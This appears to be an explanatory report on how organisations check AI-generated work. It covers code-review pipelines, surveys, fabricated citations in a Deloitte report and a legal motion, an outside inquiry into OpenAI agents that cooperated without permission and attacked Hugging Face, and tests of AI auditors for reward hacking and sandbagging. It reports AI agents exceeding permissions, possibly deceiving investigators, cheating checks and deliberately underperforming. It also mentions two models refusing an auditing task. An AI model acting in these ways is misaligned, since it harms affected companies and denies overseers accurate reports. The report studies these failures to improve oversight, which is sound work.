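AI makes it easy to produce unnecessary text that people then have to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York. An AI system drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response, and the staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

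Suppose a developer needs 42 minutes to review a small program, as the unaided developers did on average, and finds half of its problems. In an eight-hour day, that developer can review about 11 programs. If a coding agent writes 110, the developer can carefully review a tenth of them that day and would find about 5% of all the problems. The developer could instead spend four minutes on each program, but nobody knows how many fewer problems they would find in each. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists fatigue and automation bias in reviewers of AI-written code among the effects that still need study.

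Expert review is also expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce one study for a leading economics journal. At that price, reproducing 300 studies would cost about $110,000.

If a team cannot read everything, a random sample can at least limit how high the error rate could be. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If a share p of all outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

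(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. For other samples without errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation, unless the sample is very small. With ten outputs, the exact bound is 25.9%, while dividing 3 by ten gives 30%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer would notice every error. If the reviewer detects only a share d of them, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − pd)³⁰⁰, and the bound grows to 0.99% divided by d.

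| Share of errors the reviewer detects | 95% upper bound after 300 outputs with no errors found |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 3.3% |

Biro and colleagues' physicians would fall roughly in the last row. Planted errors can be used to estimate d, but a small test leaves the estimate uncertain. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

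The bound is the same whether the 300 come from 10,000 outputs or a million, as long as every output had the same chance of selection. But 1% of a million is 10,000 wrong outputs, and sampling leaves nearly all of them uncorrected. It is also poor at detecting rare, dangerous errors. If one prescription in a thousand contained a fatal dose, a sample of 300 would miss the problem 74% of the time, even with a perfect reviewer. A hospital would have to check the doses in every prescription and keep sampling for the less serious text. It would also need a new sample whenever the developer changed the model, because the old sample came from a model no longer in use.

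## Observation and surveys: how organisations check AI work now

In May 2026, people and AI agents at Anthropic added about 2,500 changes a day to its main code repository, and by September they were adding more than 30,000. An unaided developer in the code-review trial described earlier could have reviewed about 11 small programs a day. At that pace, Anthropic would need some 2,700 people to review every change. An organisation in this position has to combine several kinds of check and decide which changes a person will read.

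### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the checks that a change goes through before it reaches customers. The change's author submits it as a pull request, a proposal that others can examine before the team merges it into the shared code. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, as long as faults in the merged code do not become more common.

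| Stage | What happens | Kind of check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) | Mechanical |
| Before the pull request | A second Claude agent reads the change in a fresh context | Same model |
| Pull request | A computer runs tests on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge | Mechanical |
| Pull request | Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding | Same model |
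| Pull request | Claude does a separate security review | Same model |
| Pull request | A classifier decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve | Human, for some changes |
| Merge | A computer repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest code | Mechanical |
| After the merge | Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do | Human |

"Same model" in this table covers every version of Claude. If one version wrote a change and another reviewed it, that would be a cross-model check within a family.

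How reliable the mechanical checks are depends on who wrote the tests, since a model that has misread a task may repeat the misreading in its tests. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test that can reduce this risk. An end-to-end test uses the running program as a customer would, for instance by adding an item to a cart and paying for it. It can reveal a feature that fails even though each part passes its own tests. In a property test, someone states a rule that must always hold, such as "an account balance never becomes negative", and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. The agent that misunderstood the task may also have written the rule, however, so the rule may repeat the mistake. A differential test is the comparison of old and new versions mentioned earlier, so the new code's author has no influence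 on the expected results.

In the parallel review, some agents search for bugs and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. Several searchers can find more bugs than one, because a single report is enough to start a vote. The voters then remove false alarms, but they can't add a bug that every searcher missed. They may also discard a real bug if they misunderstand the code in the same way as the agent that wrote it.

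When Anthropic launched this reviewer as a product in March, it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Claude found more to comment on than people had, but the figure doesn't measure how many bugs it missed.

Human review depends on the classifier's rating, so nobody has to check a dangerous change that is rated harmless. As a safeguard, some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists these parts as billing, the program that installs updates and the files that configure the automated checks.

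According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly fixes what a reviewer has found before the code's author gets back. Claude can therefore write a change, find a fault, confirm it and repair it before a person has read any of the code. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

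InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. That limits what a human approver can contribute, because someone who doesn't know the surrounding code may confirm that a change works without noticing that it duplicates something or conflicts with another team's plans.

The team also tests its AI reviewer by turning each past incident into a test case. It keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. This is a good way to check whether the reviewer would catch a known error, but the test cases include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

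Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the reviewer. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company launched another set of reviewing agents in November. The process also has little managerial independence by the IEEE standard's criteria, because the team that ships the product decides how much checking it needs.

### What a fall in reverted changes shows

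From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. A sudden increase in obvious faults would probably have pushed that share up, so the figures are reassuring. They don't show that fewer faults got through, because the team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. Leaving aside changes that the team undoes for other reasons,

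share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that the team reverts.

The result can fall when any of the three factors falls. Suppose 5% of a team's changes are faulty in both months, but people notice a smaller share of the faults in September.

| Hypothetical team | June | September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 100 |
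| Noticed and reverted | 20 (2%) | 24 (1.2%) |
| Unnoticed | 30 | 76 |

The reverted share falls by 40%, as it did at Anthropic, while the number of unnoticed faults more than doubles. Anthropic's process aims to have people read less of the code, and they might well notice fewer faults if they do.

The share can also fall for harmless reasons. The team repairs some faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. If agents split their work into smaller pull requests, each is less likely to contain a fault. The September changes had been in use for only a few weeks when Wang's account appeared on October 15, so some of their faults may not have come to light yet. And if the code did improve, the reason may be that newer versions of Claude wrote better code. Without a comparison group, the figures cannot show how much the review process contributed.

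The team also watches the rate of incidents, but it can count only those it knows about. In April, Anthropic published an account of three earlier changes that had made its products perform worse, which the cloud company Tenki quotes on its blog. One, a bug in how the software stored Claude's reasoning, had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Until somebody found it, it would have counted as a success in a record of reverted changes. Another lowered scores on Anthropic's own evaluations by 3%, and the company reverted it four days after release.

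To estimate how many faults remain, the team could use random samples and planted errors, as with human reviewers.

### A critic's log of second-model reviews

Every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, and paddo mainly objects that five Claudes share any blind spot that one has. The experiments on same-model checks support this, since most of the errors still passed a vote over nine self-checks. Tests and people can catch some of what Claude misses, but a change that the classifier places in the lowest tier may reach the shared code after only Claude has read it.

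In the blogger paddo's own projects, a different model (OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini) reviews each change after Claude. Claude then checks the new findings against the code and discards the ones it considers false. From September 20 to October 27, the logs contained 597 reports from second models, 51 of which paddo could match to a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of the 51, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok independently found a bug that could count a refund twice after the payment service Stripe failed to respond in time. Another bug let one user read another user's files.

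The log is good evidence that serious bugs can pass a review by Claude and that other models can find them, since a few confirmed cases are enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The second models found 44 serious bugs, but in only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Reviews of the same change are not independent observations, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 51.

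The counts are also uncertain. Programmers or agents added code between some of the paired reviews, so some of the bugs were not in the code Claude reviewed. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a higher setting might have found more. The blogger used a small model to extract the counts from the reports and checked only some of the counts by hand.

Claude also decided which findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them. If it has a blind spot, it may have rejected correct findings for the same reason it missed the bugs. It may also have accepted false findings that sounded convincing. The blogger calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark".

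The log also has no matching set of second reviews by Claude, so readers cannot tell from it whether using a different model made the difference. Any second review may find something new. In Song's controlled comparison, another fresh review by Claude also found more errors, and GPT-5.4's larger contribution may have come from greater skill. The blogger could investigate this by randomly assigning each change that Claude had passed to a second review by either Claude or another model. A test that triggers each reported bug would be a more reliable way to confirm it than Claude's opinion.

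In a separate experiment, paddo had models redo real changes from a working project and graded the results with the tests that accompanied the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same message to users in all four runs, even at higher effort, while Claude Sonnet never omitted it in 80 runs. On another change, every model failed. These are selected examples of models writing code, not reviewing it, but they fit the pattern from the controlled experiments.

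### What people say they do

Few organisations describe their checks as fully as Anthropic does. Most of the evidence about other firms comes from surveys, many of them funded by companies that sell AI or data products.

In November, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a survey of UK business leaders by the market-research company GWI. The leaders were using one AI to check facts from another, although they knew that AI makes mistakes. Of those surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found that the output was wrong or misleading. Afterwards, 35% received customer complaints and 26% had financial losses.

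Databox's *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026) gives more detail on how people check AI outputs. Databox, which sells software for analysing business data, surveyed just over 100 business users in June. It asked what they had done in the past 30 days to verify an AI's output, and respondents could choose several answers.

| Method | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Asked a different AI the same question | 37% |
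| Made a rough mental check | 32% |
| Compared the answer with a number they already trusted | 30% |
| Asked a colleague to look at it | 29% |
| Recalculated the numbers from the source data | 23% |
| Ran the same request again in the same AI | 15% |
| Checked the AI's reasoning step by step | 15% |
| Nothing they would call verifying | 14% |

Cross-model checks were more than twice as common as repeating the request in the same AI. But only about a quarter of those who reported any check had gone back to the source data. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, so Databox goes too far in dismissing a second AI's answer as "a second guess". But agreement means little if the user gave both models the same incomplete spreadsheet.

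The amount of checking a survey finds depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinn, in *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year*, reports that 99% of 1,000 decision-makers said their staff regularly check AI outputs, in a survey the polling company Censuswide carried out for UnlikelyAI, an AI company. Salivio (2026), in *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*, reports that only 27% of UK marketing leaders always review AI output before using it, and that 12% rarely or almost never do. Both results could be true of the same firm. A manager can honestly say that staff check "regularly" if they glance at most outputs, and the UnlikelyAI survey counted quick "sense checks". Managers may also know the company's policy better than they know what their staff do when busy.

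Time spent checking is no clearer a guide. According to TechRound, the UnlikelyAI survey found that employees in large organisations spend an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and another 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing the results. Glean's *The UK’s AI policies are stronger than its verification habits* reports a similar split, with workers spending 38% of their AI-related time on supervision and repair and 36% on producing the work. Glean, which sells workplace AI, included supplying missing context and rerunning requests in the 38%. Neither survey separates careful checking from cleaning up or shows how many errors the time prevented.

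### What survey figures can establish

Surveys usually count people who have ever had a problem, whereas a false acceptance rate counts wrong outputs. In the Databox survey, 74% of respondents had at some point used an AI-generated number in a decision, report or other shared work and later learned that it was wrong. Suppose someone relies on n AI outputs after checking them, and each has the same chance q of being wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

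1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A user who receives 100 outputs with an error rate of 1% has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong output. For a user who receives ten outputs with an error rate of 10%, the chance is 65%. The two users would give nearly the same answers in a survey that asked whether they had ever received a wrong output, although the second user's outputs are ten times as likely to be wrong.

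The same formula helps explain why 91% of the daily users in Databox's sample reported such a mistake. People who use AI more often have more chances to encounter an error, so the figure doesn't show that they check less carefully. None of these figures include undiscovered mistakes.

Surveys that ask different questions produce very different totals. Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* reports on a survey of 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 other workers, conducted for the software company GoTo between November 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the IT leaders said AI mistakes had affected customers, clients and profits. That is far below Databox's 74%, but a mistake in a shared report may not reach a customer, and an IT leader may never hear of it.

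Small samples add further uncertainty. The survey of marketing leaders had 75 respondents, so its 27% represents about 20 people. Even if the researchers had drawn those 75 at random, the true share could plausibly lie between 18% and 38%. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) used a stronger method. After piloting the survey, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of businesses between January and April and completed 3,503 interviews. This sample supports much firmer statements about UK businesses as a whole, but it can't correct for a manager who overestimates how carefully staff check AI work.

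Databox avoided this last problem in one part of its survey by testing people instead of asking them. Respondents saw an AI-generated business summary with three errors, along with the underlying data, and picked out the errors from a list that also contained three false criticisms. Only 5% found all three errors, 51% found one and 25% found none, which leaves 19% who found two. On average they missed about 65% of the errors, close to the rate for physicians who edited faulty draft messages. More than a quarter also chose at least one false criticism.

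Among respondents who engaged with the test, those who said they recalculate numbers from source data found nearly three times as many errors as those who ask another AI. Only about two dozen people in the whole survey said they recalculate, and they may have been more careful or better with figures to begin with. The test therefore can't show how much the others would improve if their employers required them to recalculate.

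## Case reports: invented references, and an investigation that relied on the model under investigation

A case report follows one error from its source to the person who noticed it, so readers can see which checks it passed. A survey can count the people who remember acting on a wrong AI answer, but it rarely reveals how the answer got through. One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible despite a particular check, but it can't show how often that happens. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only errors that somebody found.

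### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on income support. The A$440,000 contract was for an independent check of whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist.

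Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed that the team could analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that runs on older OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete and format the citations. Both tasks probably looked clerical. For the citations, the team supplied its full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte's staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

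Accounting Times credits Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, with discovering the problem. He found more than a dozen fabricated points that the report attributed to his colleagues. On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about four of the references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released this enquiry with its letters to Deloitte.

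Two of the four references were to books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. The report cited one of the books on five pages. The third reference was to a law journal article that apparently does not exist either. The fourth was to a real article by Terry Carney but gave the wrong title. According to the enquiry, the report cited it to support a point about software design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on social security.

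These four were only part of the problem. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) found that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The first version also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are hard to reconcile. In its letter of 2 September, the firm said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its training and policies. Six weeks later, the chief executive apologised to the department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte (2025)). A proper review accepted false references if the first account is right, but if the second is right, no proper review took place, and the case is evidence about the firm's discipline more than about how well its reviewers detect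 errors.

Deloitte and its client also disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the client of the cause of the errors. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. She demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a Greens press release about a Senate hearing, reports that Deloitte repaid that amount, less than a quarter of the contract's value. The Department of Finance told the senators that it had learned of the errors from the media.

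Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a new review of the report. The firm called this review independent, but it was a second-line review at best, since the firm was examining its own work. Deloitte then assured the department that the corrections did not affect any finding or recommendation. That may well be true, because the main work was an analysis of computer code and the references supported the surrounding discussion. But the assurance came from the firm whose earlier review had failed, and readers of the report could not easily check it.

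### A law firm's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion with the US Bankruptcy Court in Manhattan for the liquidators in the Prince Global Holdings case. Nine days later, the firm told the judge in a letter that the motion contained AI "hallucinations" and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). The motion included fabricated and misquoted legal authorities (Wilbur, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, 2026). The firm's list of the errors ran to three pages (ABA Journal, *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*).

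The firm admitted that its standard review process had missed the errors before filing (Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found them. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, called that firm to thank it and apologise (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In both cases, reviewers inside the organisation missed the errors and an outsider caught them. In litigation, the opposing lawyers are managerially and financially independent of the firm whose work they check, and they gain from finding its mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell knew about its errors within about a week. Nobody had the job of attacking Deloitte's report, so its errors remained for about seven weeks, until a reader who knew the field recognised that something was wrong. If fewer specialists had been paying attention to the subject,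 the invented references might never have been found.

The consequences for lawyers vary with their conduct. Sullivan & Cromwell reported its errors to the judge and corrected them. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 another New York federal judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ended a case as a sanction because a lawyer had repeatedly filed false AI-generated citations. She objected to lawyers' failure to verify AI results, not to their use of AI for research and writing.

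### The cheap check that both organisations needed

Looking up the sources would have caught the invented references in both documents. Deloitte's team already had its full list of sources, so a program could first have compared every reference in the finished report with that list and flagged each title that the AI had added or changed. This assumes that the original list was correct, which a catalogue search could have confirmed. At two minutes per reference, a person can look up 200 references by hand in less than seven hours.

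Court decisions are just as easy to look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free lookup tools from the Free Law Project, which publishes US court records.

Asking an AI to confirm its own output is no substitute for checking an independent source. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these decisions was real and received a false confirmation. The check used the same model in the same conversation, and it missed an error that a search of court records would have exposed.

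Looking up Carney's article would have shown that Deloitte had the title wrong, but not whether the article supported the point Deloitte cited it for. Hicks makes a similar point about legal work, where mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a lookup can't catch a bad argument.

### How many court cases there are

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents. For each case, the database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records the court, the party that used AI, the tool if known, what the AI invented and any penalty. It had 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that a separate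 British tracker had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October.

The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases can take months to reach the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 cases in the database in late December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added about a quarter of the older cases after the year ended. If the figure for the third quarter of 2026 grew in the same proportion, it would rise from 376 to about 500, above the present figure for the first quarter.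 The first quarter's figure may also grow, though probably by less, since there has been more time to add its cases.

Charlotin thinks that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The 2,334 cases in the database are indeed few compared with the number of documents that lawyers and litigants file. But the database doesn't show what share of filings contain invented citations, let alone what share of invented citations get past a reviewer. It omits errors that lawyers fixed before filing and errors that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed. It may also omit errors that the parties corrected without a court decision about them. Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, so the total is a poor guide to how often review fails in law firms.

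### An inquiry on the developer's terms

A false citation is easy to catch because a reader can check it against a catalogue. Investigators who want to know what a group of AI agents did, and why, may have only long records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks cooperated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. They reported their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI-written patches. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined the investigation as a METR contractor.

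The investigators had only some of the independence that IEEE's standard describes. They took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They formed their own view of the events, but OpenAI supplied all the evidence. They could ask for more data and question OpenAI's researchers, and they spoke to nine of them in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

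OpenAI also had a large say in the inquiry's scope. It chose the period the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, one of which it had requested. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

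Before publication, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. Their report states that it had not. They also disclose that they worried a bad experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions.

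One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for involving outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

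The evidence improved because the outside investigators pressed for more. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording a single agent's run. It had selected these by searching for signs of the attack. The investigation was planned to last two days, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report.

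### Delegating the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, three people working 2,000 hours a year each would need more than 13 years to read them.

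Reading a random sample would not have solved the problem either. By the same estimate, the average transcript was as long as seven or eight novels and would take one person about 60 hours to read. In six ten-hour days, the three investigators could have read about three transcripts between them.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, looked for patterns in the transcripts and picked out passages for the investigators to read. Even the resulting analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

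GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI research model probably accounted for the rest. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed its own transcripts, it was doing a same-model check in a fresh context. Its analysis of the other transcripts was a cross-model check, but both models came from OpenAI and may have shared training data and habits. Wijk and colleagues give three reasons why relying on GPT-5.6 Sol limits their conclusions.

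Wijk and colleagues expect their analysis to contain errors they did not catch. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

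The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one summary, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent under study had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the same conduct, it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents in the group had approved the action. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

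A second opinion from the same model made the account worse. The earlier experiments suggest that a second run will often share the first one's leniency. The investigators fear that other summaries were also too charitable, or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

Their method also gave no protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the incident in ways it knew were unwanted, so it might have done so again while analysing the evidence. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but they are not confident they would have detected one. Deception is a different problem from correlated errors. Running more copies of a model can reveal random mistakes, but it offers little protection if the copies have the same reason to mislead.

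### What the investigators could check

The investigators checked the agents' work by hand as far as they could. This was difficult because a passage of an agent's reasoning often made no sense without a long stretch of context, and the analysis agents' reports were also hard to follow. For some episodes in the report, the investigators could not read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

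They could check other matters with definite answers more thoroughly. To find out whether the transcripts covered the incident, they randomly chose 100 messages between agents and looked for the transcript in which each was sent. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also obtained the exact times of 20 actions from OpenAI and used them to test their method for estimating the times of the rest.

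These checks make it unlikely that a large part of the incident was missing from the evidence. They give much less support to the descriptions of the agents' reasons and attitudes, which depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The report is therefore more trustworthy on how many agents took part than on how they thought about what they were doing.

Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The amount of evidence supports their view. The AI's reading of the transcripts was unreliable, but it covered all of them, and people could have carefully read only a tiny fraction in that time.

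A different model might have reduced the risk, however. OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would have avoided sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. That model would probably have been weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol and made more mistakes, but it could still have given a second reading of the most important episodes. The investigators could then have concentrated on those where the two models disagreed.

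Planting transcripts with known misconduct among the others would also have given them an error rate to report along with their doubts.

### A test of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, took up this question after reading the inquiry's warnings. They used MALT, a METR collection of transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks, and treated its human reviewers' labels as the ground truth. They gave the transcripts to five AI auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They had also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task when given METR's original instructions.

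The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task's checks, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities. An agent might sandbag, for instance, because it expects a penalty for having dangerous skills.

Stricter auditors also accuse more innocent agents, so Hall and Thompson compared the auditors with each set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts. At that setting, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Their false acceptance rate for sandbagging was therefore about 20%, compared with around 70% for models checking their own answers in two of the earlier experiments.

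The comparison makes the auditors look somewhat better than they are. An agent that rewrites its own scoring program leaves clear evidence in the transcript, but a model that misreads a medical image leaves none. Most of the sandbagging was also artificial, since researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed these instructions from the record of its reasoning. A model that hides its abilities without being told to may leave different or fewer traces.

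The pilot also doesn't settle how far to trust GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson had only begun to study whether a model judges other models from the same company fairly. Deciding whether a transcript contains misconduct is also a simpler job for an auditor than explaining how hundreds of agents worked together.

### False alarms when misconduct is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common misconduct is. Let b be the share of transcripts that contain misconduct, s the share of those that the auditor catches and f the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. The share of alarms that are justified is then

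b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

For sandbagging, s is about 0.8 when f is 0.05. Suppose an organisation has an auditor check 10,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts with misconduct | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |

If one transcript in a hundred contains misconduct, about six out of seven alarms are false. If one in a thousand does, a person has to examine more than 60 flagged transcripts to find each real case. At that rate, even an auditor that caught every case of misconduct would raise the share of justified alarms only from 1.6% to 2%.

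At a rate of 1%, the auditor would still reduce the number of transcripts people have to read from 10,000 to 575. But 20 cases of misconduct would remain among the 9,425 that nobody reads.

The organisation could have a second AI auditor recheck the 575 flagged transcripts. If the second auditor had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first auditor's, about 25 false alarms and 64 real cases would remain. If its errors instead had the cross-family correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found on a different task, about 147 false alarms and 68 real cases would remain, so roughly two out of three alarms would still be false.

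OpenAI had selected the transcripts for the inquiry into its agents because they were connected with the incident, so at most a minority were free of misconduct. Misconduct was therefore hardly rare enough to be a problem for the inquiry, and the main danger was that the analysis agents would excuse it. Rarity is more of a concern for a company that checks all of its agents' everyday work, because nearly all of those transcripts may be free of misconduct.

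Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An organisation can make such an estimate without knowing which alarms are false. If the auditor flags a share q of all transcripts, then

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

With q at 5.75%, s at 80% and f at 5%, the estimate is 1%.

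This works well when misconduct is common. If the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts, the estimate is that 10% contain misconduct. If f is really 5.5% instead of 5%, the true share is 9.4%, which is close to that estimate. When misconduct is rare, the same error in f matters much more. If the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, the true share is 0.3% if f is 5.5%, and 1.7% if f is 4.5%. People would first have to label about 7,300 innocent transcripts to know f to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence.

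## Rules and audits: who is required to check, and what is known of the effect

OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate its agents, and it set most of the terms. US banks have had less choice, because from 2011 regulators expected them to have each model validated by people who had not built it. According to the website RiskTemplate (2026), examiners criticised banks for gaps such as missing records of that work. Bank validation is the most developed example of organisational independence, although US regulators loosened their guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI from it.

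### The three lines in a bank

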